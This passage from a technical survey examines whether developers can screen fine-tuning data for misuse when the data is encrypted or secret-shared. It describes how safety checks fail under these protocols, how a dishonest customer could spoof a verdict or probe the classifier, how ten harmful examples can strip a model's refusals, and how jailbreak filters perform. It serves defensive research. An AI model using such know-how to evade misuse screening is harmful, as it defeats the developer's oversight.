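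Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, describe how several organisations can jointly adapt RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT. They consider training under encryption impractical for this setting, so each organisation trains on its own machine without encryption. It encrypts only the change to the final classification layer before uploading it, and the server combines these changes without decrypting them.

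Encrypted inference has been run on larger models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) implements it for a model with eight billion weights, but inference avoids the backward pass and weight updates that make training so computationally demanding. None of these 2026 systems trains a larger model under encryption than Frery and colleagues' billion-weight Llama, and even in that case the server handles only the linear steps. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which uses secret sharing instead, also notes that only a few studies have adapted large language models under homomorphic encryption.

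### Who can read what

Neither of the two main designs includes a misuse check, so the last row of the table shows who could read the result if a developer ran one on the encrypted data.

| | Rho and colleagues | Frery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Customer | Customer |
| Base model's weights | Server operator | Customer and server operator |
| Adapter | Nobody in normal use: the server stores the ciphertext, and the customer has the key | Customer |
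| Tuned model's outputs | Customer | Customer |
| Verdict of a check on the encrypted data | Customer | Customer |

Data screening fails because the classifier's scores would also be ciphertexts. Kanpak and colleagues point out that a server working on ciphertexts can't "inspect, compare, or branch on a value". Microsoft's service ends a job when a score is too high, but a server that sees only ciphertexts can't tell when that happens.

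The customer could decrypt the verdict and report it to the developer, but a dishonest customer would report a pass whatever the result. An honest customer would also be at risk, because a dishonest developer could send a ciphertext containing part of a patient's letter and claim that it was the verdict. Kanpak and colleagues identify the same problem in their own system, where the organisations that jointly hold the key can't distinguish a deceptive decryption request from a legitimate one, so they have to assume that the server's requests are honest.

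Model screening fails for a different reason in each design. In Rho and colleagues' system, the developer can run its own test prompts on the tuned model, because the base weights and the encrypted adapter are both on its server. But the answers depend on the encrypted adapter, so they are encrypted too, and only the customer can read them. In Frery and colleagues' system, the server operator can't run the test because it doesn't have the adapter. A customer could run the test and send back the answers, but the operator couldn't tell whether they came from the tuned model or the base model.

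Monitoring how the model is used after training is no easier. In Rho and colleagues' design, the customer's inputs and the model's outputs pass through the server as ciphertext. In Frery and colleagues' design, the customer may not need the server after training, because it has the adapter and can download the base model. If the customer keeps using the server, the operator sees only encrypted intermediate values.

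These checks fail because only the customer holds the key and neither protocol gives the developer a result it can trust. Researchers are working on additions that might change this. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a way to filter jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) during encrypted inference, and a protocol could also include a misuse check that reveals its result to the developer.

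### What the developer can still do

Checks on the customer's identity and business purpose work as before. The developer can also restrict encrypted fine-tuning to hospitals or law firms that have signed a contract. But it then has to trust the customer about the data, because it can't compare the file with the stated purpose.

The server operator also learns roughly how large a job is. Frery and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't hide the number of computations or their timing. The operator might therefore notice that a customer who promised to train on thousands of letters had sent only a handful of examples. But small jobs are often innocent, and a large file can contain harmful examples, so the operator could at most use a job's size as a reason to question the customer.

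Rho and colleagues' design leaves the developer with more control because training takes place on the developer's server. The developer chooses the adapter size and training settings, and could use the gentler settings that reduce accidental damage to a model's refusals. It could also mix in its own refusal examples, a partial remedy that Qi and colleagues tested, because encrypting them requires only the customer's public key. But it couldn't measure how well these measures had worked for a particular customer.

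The customer needs the server for every prediction, so the developer could also withdraw the tuned model if the police or a victim reported misuse. In Frery and colleagues' design, however, the customer chooses the data, training method and settings, and keeps the finished adapter. Closing the customer's account would therefore only prevent further training on that server.

### Does this matter for open-weight models?

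For open-weight models, encryption takes away very little control, because anyone with suitable hardware can already train them without any checks. Local fine-tuning, which Frery and colleagues mention as the alternative to their protocol, protects the data just as well.

Someone who wanted to remove Llama's refusals would have no good reason to do it under encryption. The encrypted job estimated above would take 12.5 days, whereas unencrypted LoRA training on the same few examples would probably take minutes, even on a laptop GPU.

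The objection is largely right for these models, because an encrypted service would add little to what people who might misuse them can already do. Frery and colleagues say the work is outsourced because many organisations lack the hardware and technical skill to do it themselves. This partly answers the objection, since many people who might misuse a model lack them too, and a service that couldn't read their data would help them. But Tinker already offers them hosted fine-tuning without committing itself to check their data.

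It doesn't apply to closed models. Customers can't download the weights, so they can only fine-tune the model through the developer's own service or a partner such as Microsoft. A customer who fails the checks might turn to an open-weight model, but would lose whatever the closed model does better. Hiding the data from the developer would therefore remove a barrier that customers can't otherwise avoid if they want to fine-tune the closed model.

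Frery and colleagues' protocol isn't suitable for closed models, because a customer could use it to copy the weights. With the small matrix W from the introduction, a customer who sends an encrypted (1, 0, 0) gets back (2, 1, 0), which is the first column of W. Two more requests reveal the other columns. A layer with 2,048 inputs would take 2,048 requests, and the server couldn't flag them as suspicious because it receives only ciphertexts. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) try to prevent the same kind of theft in a reversed arrangement, where the customer runs a public base model and the server holds a private adapter. They disguise the adapter's matrices so that a customer can't easily work them out from the answers. Their system handles only inference and keeps only the adapter secret.

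Rho and colleagues' design fits closed models better, since the customer receives only final results and not the output of each layer. They don't claim that it prevents model theft. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) also aims to adapt a proprietary model while hiding the customer's text from the developer and the model's weights from the customer, but it disguises the embeddings instead of encrypting them.

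If a developer offered Rho and colleagues' method for a closed chat model, a customer could submit ten harmful examples and then receive harmful answers that nobody else could read, computed on the developer's hardware. This is a distant prospect for now because the method requires so much computation. It has so far trained only a two-layer classifier, which generates no text and has no refusals that fine-tuning could remove. Even a small chat model has hundreds of times as many weights.

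## Fine-tuning on secret-shared data: SecP-Tuning

*SecP-Tuning* describes a system in which two servers run the developer's model on the customer's data, and neither server can read the model or the data. The customer secret-shares the data and the developer secret-shares the model, so each server gets one piece of every number. With homomorphic encryption, only the customer's key can decrypt the results, but with secret sharing the parties agree beforehand who receives both pieces of a result, so they could arrange for the developer to receive the result of a misuse check.

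The paper sets three confidentiality goals. The customer must not learn the developer's weights, and the developer must not learn the training data or the tuned parameters. The tuned parameters must stay hidden because a tuned model can memorise some of its training data, which the developer might then recover.

### A soft prompt instead of new weights

SecP-Tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a soft prompt, which is a series of extra vectors placed before the embeddings of the customer's text. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so training can adjust them freely. The tuned model is the base model together with this prompt, which can still change the model's behaviour a good deal.

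SecP-Tuning uses RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the model that Kanpak and colleagues adapted. The model has 24 layers and represents each word fragment with 1,024 numbers, so a soft prompt of 50 vectors contains 51,200 numbers. To make the search manageable, SecP-Tuning adjusts only 500 numbers and expands them into the full prompt with a fixed random matrix.

### One training step

Suppose a customer wants to classify film reviews. A training example reads "Best film ever. It was", followed by a blank, and its label is "great". The customer puts the current soft prompt in front of the review's vectors, splits the result into two pieces and sends one to each server. The servers, which already hold the pieces of the developer's weights, run the model together by exchanging messages, and each ends up with one piece of the prediction for the blank.

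Both servers send their pieces to the customer, who adds them to get the prediction. The customer then compares the prediction with the label to compute the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and searches for a better prompt. Both steps run on the customer's own machine without encryption.

The search uses CMA-ES, a method that needs no gradients (calculations of how each number should change). In each round, it tests 20 candidate prompts and draws the next 20 from around those with the lowest loss. The search stops after at most 8,000 runs of the model, or 400 rounds.

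### Why some operations are expensive

Suppose the servers have to multiply two secret-shared numbers, 7 and 8. A helper that both servers trust picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and gives each server a piece of both numbers and of their product, 6. The servers reveal to each other only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 8 − 2 = 6, which disclose nothing about the secrets as long as the helper's numbers stay hidden. The product they want is

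(3 + 4) × (2 + 6) = 6 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 24 = 56

Each server can compute its piece of this sum on its own, because it only has to multiply its pieces of the hidden numbers by the revealed 4 and 6. One multiplication therefore takes one exchange of messages, and the servers can do many multiplications in the same exchange.

Comparing two hidden numbers is much slower, taking seven exchanges for the 64-bit numbers such systems use. Softmax, which Rho and colleagues also replaced, requires finding the largest of many scores. For 512 scores, this takes nine successive rounds of comparisons.

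Ordinary training adds a backward pass through the model to compute the gradients, and an optimiser that uses divisions and square roots to update the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-large on secret-shared data, these two stages took 73% of the time. With SecP-Tuning, the servers skip both stages because the customer's search needs only the model's predictions.

The other saving comes from replacing softmax with random feature attention. Standard attention computes an exponential for every pair of words. The replacement turns each word's query vector q and key vector k into 128 numbers, written φ(q) and φ(k), using cosines of random combinations of their entries. These satisfy

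exp(q · k / σ²) ≈ φ(q) · φ(k)

where σ is a constant. The servers can add up the contributions of all the keys once and reuse the totals for every query. Doubling the length of the text then roughly doubles the work, whereas with softmax it would quadruple it.

Cosines are also awkward on split data, so the researchers designed a shortcut. The helper picks a random angle t and distributes pieces of t, sin t and cos t. To find cos x, the servers reveal only δ = x + t, then use

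cos x = cos δ cos t + sin δ sin t

Since both servers know δ, they only multiply their secret shares by known numbers. The operation takes one exchange. Without this shortcut, the new attention was slower than softmax on texts of 64 and 128 tokens.

### Speed and accuracy

On a fast local network, one iteration of SecP-Tuning with a 512-token text took 55 seconds and generated 57 gigabytes of traffic. Full fine-tuning on secret-shared data generated 971 gigabytes. Tuning a soft prompt with gradients was even worse, at 882 seconds and 1,116 gigabytes, because the extra prompt vectors add work to both the forward and backward passes.

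The paper reports 652 seconds per iteration for full fine-tuning and so claims a speedup of about 12. But its times for the three stages add up to 792 seconds, and only that total is consistent with its statement that the last two stages take 73% of the time. With that total, the speedup for one iteration would be about 14.

Complete training runs are a better guide to the speedup than single iterations, because a search without gradients needs many iterations. On the film reviews, SecP-Tuning took 8.8 hours and sent 14.2 terabytes of data, compared with 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes for full fine-tuning. That makes it 7.5 times as fast, a large gain but well below the 12 times that the abstract calls "end-to-end". On a slow connection of 100 megabits per second, the speedup per iteration grows to 26 times, because the servers spend most of their time waiting for messages.

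The researchers tested accuracy on five classification tasks with 16 training examples per class. The two baselines come from earlier work on unprotected data.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning with gradients | SecP-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 85.4 | 68.2 | 88.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 91.8 | 61.0 | 85.2 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 77.4 | 51.6 | 75.3 |
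| Does one sentence imply another (RTE) | 58.6 | 54.7 | 53.0 |
| Average | 79.9 | 64.1 | 76.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for MRPC, which uses the F1 score. SecP-Tuning averages 3.3 points below full fine-tuning. Its RTE result is close to guessing, since the task has two possible answers. But prompt tuning with gradients reached 77.1% on RTE when it started from a prompt already trained on a related task. On Yelp, the same gradient-free search with ordinary attention and no secret sharing scored 91.5%, so most of the drop in accuracy there probably comes from the new attention.

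*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has already improved on these figures. It runs the backward pass on secret-shared data after all, using faster versions of the slow functions. It trains a LoRA adapter for the same model on the film reviews in 2.5 hours, with 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party. Each step is complicated, but training takes only 150 steps. Average accuracy on four of the five tasks was 82.2%, compared with 76.9% for SecP-Tuning.

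Both systems were tested only on a classifier with a few hundred million weights, which doesn't write text or refuse requests. Even running a finished model on secret-shared data still has too much overhead to scale well in practice, according to *SharedRequest* (2026).

### Who sees what, and what happens if the servers collude

| | Customer | One server alone | Both servers together |
|---|---|---|---|
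| Training texts | Readable | A random-looking piece | Readable |
| Labels | Readable | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Developer's weights | Hidden | A random-looking piece | Readable |
| Soft prompt | Readable | A random-looking piece | Readable |
| Model's predictions | Readable | A random-looking piece | Readable |

The developer knows its own weights and otherwise has access only to the data on any servers it runs. *SecP-Tuning* doesn't specify who would run the servers. Its security argument assumes that an attacker controls at most one. Anyone who combined the pieces held on the two servers could reconstruct the developer's entire model and every text the customer submitted. The labels would be safer because they never leave the customer's machine, but someone with the texts could often guess them.

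A developer that ran both servers would have this access without anyone's help. A hospital would want to run one of the servers itself or choose who does, and a developer with secret weights would want the same control over the other. Xie and colleagues make the customer and the developer the two computing parties, so each holds one piece of every secret-shared value. Collusion is then no threat, because neither party has a reason to help expose its own secrets.

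The helper must also be independent, because it knows the random numbers that conceal the secrets and could recover the hidden values with the help of just one server. In the multiplication above, a server that sees the difference 4 could work out that the secret is 7 if the helper revealed that it chose 3. Both systems rely on such a helper, which would have to be an organisation that neither side could persuade to cooperate.

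Even without collusion, the customer learns something about the model from its predictions. Xie and colleagues tested this on a modified version of SecP-Tuning, in which the tuned part was an adapter belonging to the developer. By adding public sentences to its own data, a customer could build a copy that agreed with the real adapter on about 94% of film reviews, compared with 88% for a model trained only on the customer's own examples. The base model was public, so the test doesn't show that a customer could copy a secret one. But even when a protocol keeps the weights secret, the outputs it is meant to reveal can expose much of the model's behavior.

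### Agreeing on who learns the result

Whoever receives both pieces of a result can read it. In SecP-Tuning, the servers send both pieces of each prediction to the customer. They could also compute a verdict on the data and send both pieces of that to the developer. If 1 means a pass, and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits as before, one server might hold 64 and the other 37. Neither number reveals anything alone, but the developer can add them to get 101, keep the 01, and learn only that the file passed.

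In the homomorphic designs, neither side could trust the other with the verdict. With secret sharing, both sides agree on the computation beforehand, and a server that follows the agreement won't compute or release anything else. A hospital can therefore refuse a check that would search its file for a particular patient's name.

The published systems already make different choices about who learns what. SecP-Tuning gives the tuned prompt to the customer, while Xie and colleagues give the finished adapter to the developer alone, which could then test it but might also find memorised data in it. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) offers a mode that reveals the true and predicted labels during training. This makes the system about three times as fast, and some customers might accept it if the labels aren't sensitive.

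A verdict can also control the computation without anyone reading it. Xie and colleagues use a hidden bit o to discard training steps spoiled by arithmetic errors:

new value = old value + o × (proposed value − old value)

If a weight is 0.5 and the proposed value is 0.8, the result is 0.8 when o is 1 and 0.5 when o is 0. Neither party learns the value of o. Here the bit is used to detect numerical faults, and neither system includes a check for misuse. But the same formula could return the unchanged base model, instead of the tuned one, to a customer whose data failed such a check.

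The developer can't read the customer's data, but because it controls the weights, it can refuse to take part in any protocol that has no check. Refusing is most effective if the developer runs one of the two servers, because the other can't complete a training step without it. If two outside companies hold all the shares, the developer has to trust them to run only the approved protocol. If the weights are public, a customer who dislikes the check can train the model elsewhere.

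### What the semi-honest assumption leaves out

*SecP-Tuning* treats the customer as someone whose data needs protection, and doesn't consider misuse by the customer or what the customer's data might teach the model. Its ethics statement says that the study "does not involve ethical or moral concerns", and otherwise discusses the public datasets used in the tests.

SecP-Tuning also assumes that every party is semi-honest, which doesn't rule out harmful training examples. The researchers acknowledge that a threat model with malicious parties would be more realistic, but they rejected it because it would take much more computation and typically require additional tools such as zero-knowledge proofs.

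Adding a verdict would make this choice much harder to defend. Suppose the check fails and the correct verdict is 0, split into 64 and 36. If the customer runs the second server, it can send 37 instead of 36 without knowing anything about the first server's piece, and the developer will see a pass. A check meant to stop dishonest customers therefore needs a protocol that detects such tampering.

SecP-Tuning's division of labour also makes screening harder. Much of the harm in a fine-tuning example can lie in the answer it trains the model to give, but here the answers are the labels, which never enter the protocol. A check on the servers would cover only the customer's prompts. Even if the customer had to submit the labels for checking, it could use different ones when computing the loss on its own machine. The customer also sends new pieces to the servers at every step, so nothing ensures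 that the texts used later are the ones that passed the check at the start.

Moving the labels and the loss into the protocol would close part of this gap. Xie and colleagues already do this to protect the developer's adapter. In their protocol, the customer secret-shares both the texts and the labels, and the servers also jointly compute the loss and the update, so a check could examine the same shared examples that the training uses.

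## Running the misuse check inside the protocol: from Cerebro and Arc to a content classifier

As of October 2026, no published system appears to run a misuse check inside the encrypted or secret-shared fine-tuning of a language model. The closest systems are designed for organisations that train a model together without trusting each other. These systems can withhold a finished model that fails an agreed test, confirm that a later audit uses the original data, and trace a corrupted model to the party responsible. A developer could use some of the same techniques to make the release of a tuned model depend on a content classifier.

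### Releasing a model only on agreed conditions

*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for organisations such as banks that want to train a money-laundering detector on their combined transactions. Secure multiparty computation hides each bank's data from the others, but it also prevents the banks from seeing the model they will get. A bank might find out too late that the model mostly helps its competitors. The banks can therefore agree on a release policy, a short program that runs on the hidden model. If the program returns true, everyone receives the weights; otherwise, everyone receives zeros.

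One policy requires a minimum accuracy on a bank's own hidden test data. Another uses cross-validation to identify the bank that contributed least. With five banks, the protocol trains five models, each without one bank's data, and compares their accuracy. If the model trained without bank C is the most accurate, bank C contributed least. The banks can agree beforehand that the lowest contributor gets nothing. Everyone can read each policy's code, but inputs such as the required accuracy can stay secret.

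Zheng and colleagues tested the minimum-accuracy policy on logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. In the semi-honest setting, training on 27,000 records took about an hour, and testing the model on another 2,700 took 257 seconds. Cross-validation would take much longer because it repeats the training for every participant.

### Making sure the check sees the training data

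A check is useless if the customer can submit one file for checking and train on another, as SecP-Tuning would allow. Cerebro prevents this by having each party publish a signed commitment to its dataset. The protocol stops before training if the data it receives doesn't match the commitment. If the model later misbehaves, an outside auditor runs a separate secure computation with each party. The computation checks the party's data against its commitment again, then applies an audit function that all parties have agreed on, without showing the auditor the data. Any party that drops out of the audit is treated as malicious.

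Checking the commitments for 27,000 records of 23 numbers each took about 4.5 days with one method. A method that checks many commitments together took 2.23 hours, which is still longer than the semi-honest training.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, found a much cheaper method for their auditing system, Arc. Suppose a dataset consists of the numbers 3, 1 and 4. Its owner uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

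g(z) = 3z + z² + 4z³

and publishes a commitment to it. The owner then secret-shares the three numbers among the servers. To check that the numbers are the same, the servers pick a random value for z, say 2, and compute 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 42. This takes very little communication, because each server only multiplies its pieces by known numbers and adds them up. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial also equals 42 at z = 2.

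If the owner had shared 3, 1 and 5 instead, the servers would have computed 50 and the proof would have failed. Two different polynomials of this size can agree at no more than three values of z, and Arc picks z from a very large range, so a substitution would almost certainly be detected. The owner also adds a secret random number to the polynomial, because the result of 42 would otherwise reveal something about the data.

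After training, the model's owner gets a receipt containing the commitments and signatures. Each prediction comes with an extended receipt of about 720 bytes, which its recipient can use to request an audit later. The audit compares each party's data with the receipt and identifies any party that substitutes data or disrupts the process. The audit runs only functions from a list agreed beforehand.

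Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three servers. Fine-tuning a BERT model with 85 million weights for one pass through 2,500 examples took 5.4 days in the semi-honest setting. Arc's commitments added 11 minutes, compared with 1.1 days for commitments based on a standard hash function and 16 weeks for the kind used in Cerebro. Tying a misuse check to the training data therefore no longer adds much time, although the training itself is still very slow.

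### Poisoned data and harmful text

Arc's audits test things like fairness and how much each party's data influenced a prediction, but none of them checks for harmful text. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) argues that Cerebro can't identify even crude problems in hidden data. Its example is a skin-cancer model that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer because most of the malignant examples included one. Someone looking through the photos could notice the rulers, but Cerebro could detect them in hidden photos only if someone thought to write a test for them. A misuse check has an advantage because the developer already knows which kinds of text it wants to find.

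*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) deals with poisoning, in which someone plants training examples that make the finished model misbehave. The protocol starts when a user reports a suspicious mistake. It calculates how training on that wrong answer would change the weights, then compares this change with those it recorded for each training example at several points during training. Examples that taught the model the mistake should push the weights in a similar direction. UTrace scores each data owner on the owner's most similar examples (32 in the main image tests). It flags an owner as a poisoner if the score exceeds a threshold that innocent owners would cross only 0.1% of the time.

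The researchers tested UTrace with ten data owners and four datasets of images, malware and film reviews. It identified more than 95% of the guilty owners in a standard attack on an image classifier, even when four of the ten worked together, but almost none in two stealthier attacks with four guilty owners. For the larger image dataset, preparing the records took 374 hours in the semi-honest setting and 1,372 hours with protection against malicious servers. Tracing one mistake on a fast local network then took under a minute in the first setting and about three to four minutes in the second.

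UTrace wouldn't help much against a customer who fine-tunes a chat model to write malware. It needs someone to report a mistake, but this customer gets the answers it wants. It also needs several data owners to compare, most of them honest, while a fine-tuning job usually has only one. Cerebro's accuracy policies would favor the harmful data, because a model trained on harmful answers would do better on the customer's own harmful test examples.

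Detecting poisoning and detecting misuse also require different evidence. A poisoned photo can look ordinary, so the harm shows only in what the model learns from it. Instructions for making a weapon are recognisable before training, and a classifier can judge each example on its own. Harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals are closer to poisoning, and a content classifier would probably miss them.

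### A misuse check made from standard parts

The following design is an illustration, not a published system. A classifier reads each hidden training example, including the answer, and gives it a score. The protocol turns each score into a flag, which is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It adds up the flags f and compares the total with a limit t:

b = 1 if f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ t, and b = 0 otherwise

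The protocol then multiplies the matrix A by b, so the tuned model uses W + (bA)B instead of W + AB.

Suppose a file has five examples with the flags 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the limit is 1. The total is 2, which is over the limit, so b = 0. In the small example from the introduction, A was the column (1, 0, 2). Multiplying it by 0 gives (0, 0, 0), which makes (bA)B zero and leaves only W. For the input (1, 1, 1), the customer gets the base model's output, (3, 4, 3), instead of the tuned model's (2.9, 4, 2.8). With a limit of 2, the file would pass and the adapter would work normally.

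Multiplying A by b has the same effect as multiplying the whole product AB by b. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter with eight columns, it takes 32,768 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. If the customer will receive the adapter itself, the protocol has to multiply B by b as well. Otherwise a customer whose file failed would still receive B, which contains part of what the model learned from that file.

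Cerebro's release function works in a similar way, except that a failed check there leaves only zeros and no usable model.

### Who learns the verdict

In Rho and colleagues' homomorphic design, the developer could run this check without learning its result. The developer would apply its own unencrypted classifier to the encrypted examples, obtain an encrypted b, and multiply the encrypted A by b. The customer couldn't undo this, because the adapter stays on the developer's server. Commitments would be unnecessary if the classifier and the training used the same ciphertexts, but the developer would still have to make sure that the ciphertexts encode real text.

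*HE-Guardrail* uses the same idea for requests to an already trained model. The server computes an encrypted decision g, which should be 1 for a safe request and 0 for a harmful one, and returns

gY + (1 − g)R

where Y is the model's answer and R is a standard refusal. CKKS only approximates g, so a blocked request might give 0.01 instead of 0. The scores for four possible tokens could then be (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The refusal wins, but the 0.01 reveals which token the model would have produced. To hide it, the server adds random noise that is strong when g is near 0 and disappears when g is near 1.

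An inexact b would cause a similar problem by leaving a faint trace of the harmful adapter in the model. The server could reduce this trace by replacing b with 3b² − 2b³, which moves values near 0 or 1 even closer. This turns 0.01 into about 0.0003 and 0.99 into about 0.9997. Applying the formula again reduces 0.0003 to less than 0.000001.

This construction does not work in Frery and colleagues' design because the customer holds the adapter unencrypted, so the server has nothing to multiply by b. The server operator would instead have to rely on something the customer supplied, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier had approved the data.

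Keeping the verdict from the developer protects the customer's privacy but has practical disadvantages. The developer has to complete the slow encrypted training even when the file fails, and it can't refund the customer as Microsoft does. It also can't notice when the same customer keeps failing the check.

With multiparty computation, the parties can run the check first, reveal the verdict b to both sides, and start training only if the file passes. But the verdict needs protection against malicious parties. For logistic regression, Zheng and colleagues found that such protection made one type of protocol up to 61 times slower and another up to 3,300 times slower. Rose and colleagues' preparation step took only about 3.7 times as long with it.

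Part of the difference comes from the protocols' trust assumptions. Cerebro protects an honest party even if all the others collude, while *UTrace* assumes that a majority of the servers are honest. A customer and a developer alone cannot rely on an honest majority. Adding an independent third server could therefore greatly reduce the overhead of protecting the verdict, provided that no two of the three collude.

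### What the check would cost

A model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with P weights, LoRA training takes about 4P operations per token: 2P to run the model forwards and 2P to carry the errors back through it. Training repeats this for each of E epochs. A classifier with g weights reads each token only once, which takes 2g operations. The check therefore increases the cost of training by a fraction of

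2g / (4PE) = g / (2PE)

For a base model with 7 billion weights and three epochs of training, this gives:

| Size of the classifier | Added cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion weights | 0.24% |
| 7 billion weights | 17% |
| 70 billion weights | 167% |

A small filter adds almost no computation, but a classifier much larger than the model being tuned would take more computation than the training. The better classifiers are often larger. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did far better than the off-the-shelf filters. A language model used as a classifier also processes instructions with each example, which doubles the computation if the instructions are as long as the example.

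These figures count only multiplications and additions, which make up most of the computation on ordinary hardware. Under encryption, non-linear steps such as softmax can take most of the time, and their number doesn't shrink in proportion to a model's weights. A typical 7-billion-weight model has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while a typical 0.1-billion-weight classifier has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. The classifier has one-seventieth as many weights, but about one-fourteenth as many numbers pass through its non-linear functions. If those functions took all the time, the classifier would add about 1.2% instead of 0.24%.

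The estimate is more reliable when the classifier and the base model have the same size and design. SecP-Tuning reports that the forward pass took 27% of the time in full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. A similar classifier would need only one forward pass over the data, adding about 9% to three epochs of training. The same reasoning as above gives 11% for full fine-tuning on unprotected data. But the check would take longer if the developer had replaced softmax in the base model and used a ready-made classifier that still had it.

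The comparisons at the end add little in a secret-sharing protocol. The servers can compare 10,000 scores with the threshold in seven exchanges, the same number as for a single score, and then compare the total in another seven. Under CKKS, *HE-Guardrail* approximates a comparison by applying three polynomials in sequence, of degrees 15, 27 and 29. It skips the final softmax and compares the classifier's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", since softmax wouldn't change which is higher.

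### Encrypted text classifiers so far

Researchers have run classifiers on encrypted text, though not on fine-tuning data. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (2026), the user converts a text into numbers and encrypts them, and the server calculates a score from the encrypted numbers. The user decrypts the score and applies the threshold. This avoids all the computationally demanding non-linear steps under encryption, but a misuse check built this way would rely on the customer to report the result honestly.

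*HE-Guardrail* leaves the decision to the server and tests three methods for making it. One runs Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-weight model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, alongside a chat model of the same size. The other two look for signs of a jailbreak inside the chat model. Across the three methods, the encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones 99.7% of the time.

The classifiers' own errors were a bigger problem. Llama Guard reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak only from 11.0% to 7.1%, and it rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. The other two methods rejected at most three harmless prompts each but stopped almost none of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

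Running Llama Guard separately took about 140 gigabytes of additional memory and a second H200 GPU. The two models could instead share ciphertexts, but this halved the number of requests the system could process together, from 16 to eight. The check added no delay, because it finished while the chat model was still generating its 200-token answer. A check on encrypted fine-tuning data could similarly run on separate hardware during training, since the server doesn't need b until the adapter is finished.

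### False alarms and appeals

Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 discharge letters and the classifier wrongly flags 1.83% of them, the rate *HE-Guardrail* measured for ordinary prompts. That makes 183 false alarms. If they occur independently, a limit of about 220 flags would let almost every harmless file of this size pass. It would also leave room for more than the ten harmful examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten examples among thousands of harmless ones may do less damage than ten on their own, however.

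The developer could set a stricter limit for small files, but more files from honest customers would then fail the check. If it allowed no flags in a file of ten examples, about one in six such files from honest customers would fail. Files of medical records could fail much more often, because letters about overdoses or self-harm resemble the texts a classifier is meant to catch.

The developer's staff can't look at the 183 letters, but the protocol could show the individual flags only to the customer, who could then remove or rewrite those letters. This would help an honest hospital, but it would also show a dishonest customer which harmful examples the classifier had missed.

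A larger classifier could instead recheck the flagged examples while they remain hidden. The protocol can't skip the other examples, because that would reveal which ones were flagged. *UTrace* has the same problem when it selects the most suspicious examples, and solves it by sorting all of them without revealing the order and keeping a fixed number from the top. A misuse check could do the same and always pass the 250 highest-scoring examples to the larger classifier. For a classifier with 70 billion weights, this would add about 4% to the computation needed for training in the earlier estimate, compared with 167% for reading all 10,000. The smaller classifier would have to rank the harmful examples among the top 250, which the filters in Qi and colleagues' tests might not do reliably.

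If the file still fails, the hospital may want a person to review it. It could choose an outside reviewer acceptable to the developer, perhaps a doctor bound by professional confidentiality, and agree to show the reviewer only the flagged letters. Arc's consistency check could confirm that these letters came from the file used for training, so the hospital couldn't substitute harmless ones. But the hospital also couldn't remove patients' names first, because the edited letters would no longer match the commitment. The reviewer would have to see up to 183 complete letters.

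### Updating the classifier and repeating the check

Developers need to update their classifiers as they learn about new kinds of misuse, but the parties agree on the computation before it starts. The developer could supply the classifier's weights as a secret input, which would make updates easier and keep customers from studying the classifier. But the hospital would then not know what the classifier flags. A dishonest developer could use a classifier that flags every letter mentioning a particular patient and learn from the verdict whether that patient is in the file.

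Lycklama and colleagues mention earlier systems in which a regulator signs a commitment to a model, so that users can confirm their predictions came from that model. An independent body could do the same for misuse classifiers by testing each version and signing a commitment to its weights. The protocol would then accept only signed versions. This would protect customers, but the developer would have to wait for a new signature before responding to a new kind of misuse. In the homomorphic design, the developer would gain little from switching classifiers, because it never learns the verdict.

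Repeating the same check on the same file tells the developer nothing new, but if it can change the limit each time, it can work out how many examples the classifier flagged. For a file of 10,000 examples, it would first set the limit at 5,000, then halve the remaining range with each run until it knew the exact number after 14 verdicts. Changing the classifier as well could reveal much more, so the agreement has to fix the classifier, the limit and the number of runs for each file.

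Repeated runs also help a dishonest customer, because each verdict reveals something about what the classifier accepts. If the developer sees the verdicts, it can charge for failed attempts or close the account after several of them. In the homomorphic design, only the customer can recognise a failure, by noticing that the model behaves like the base model. The developer could keep an encrypted count of each customer's failures and add a second condition that blocks every new adapter once the count exceeds a limit. The customer would have to keep the same encryption key for every job, and the developer would have to check customers' identities so that they couldn't start again under another name.

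## Proofs about the data in place of inspection

A customer that won't show its data to the developer could instead prove something about it. The developer would then only have to check the proof, which takes far less computation than producing it. How much this helps depends on what the customer proves. For example, a proof that the training ran correctly would not rule out harmful data, because a customer can correctly fine-tune a model on instructions for making weapons.

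A proof of correct training does not establish that the data came from a declared source or that it contains nothing harmful. Researchers have demonstrated proofs of correct training steps on models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving where data came from requires help from the source, and none of the four systems below proves that a language model's training data is harmless.

### Proving a proportion

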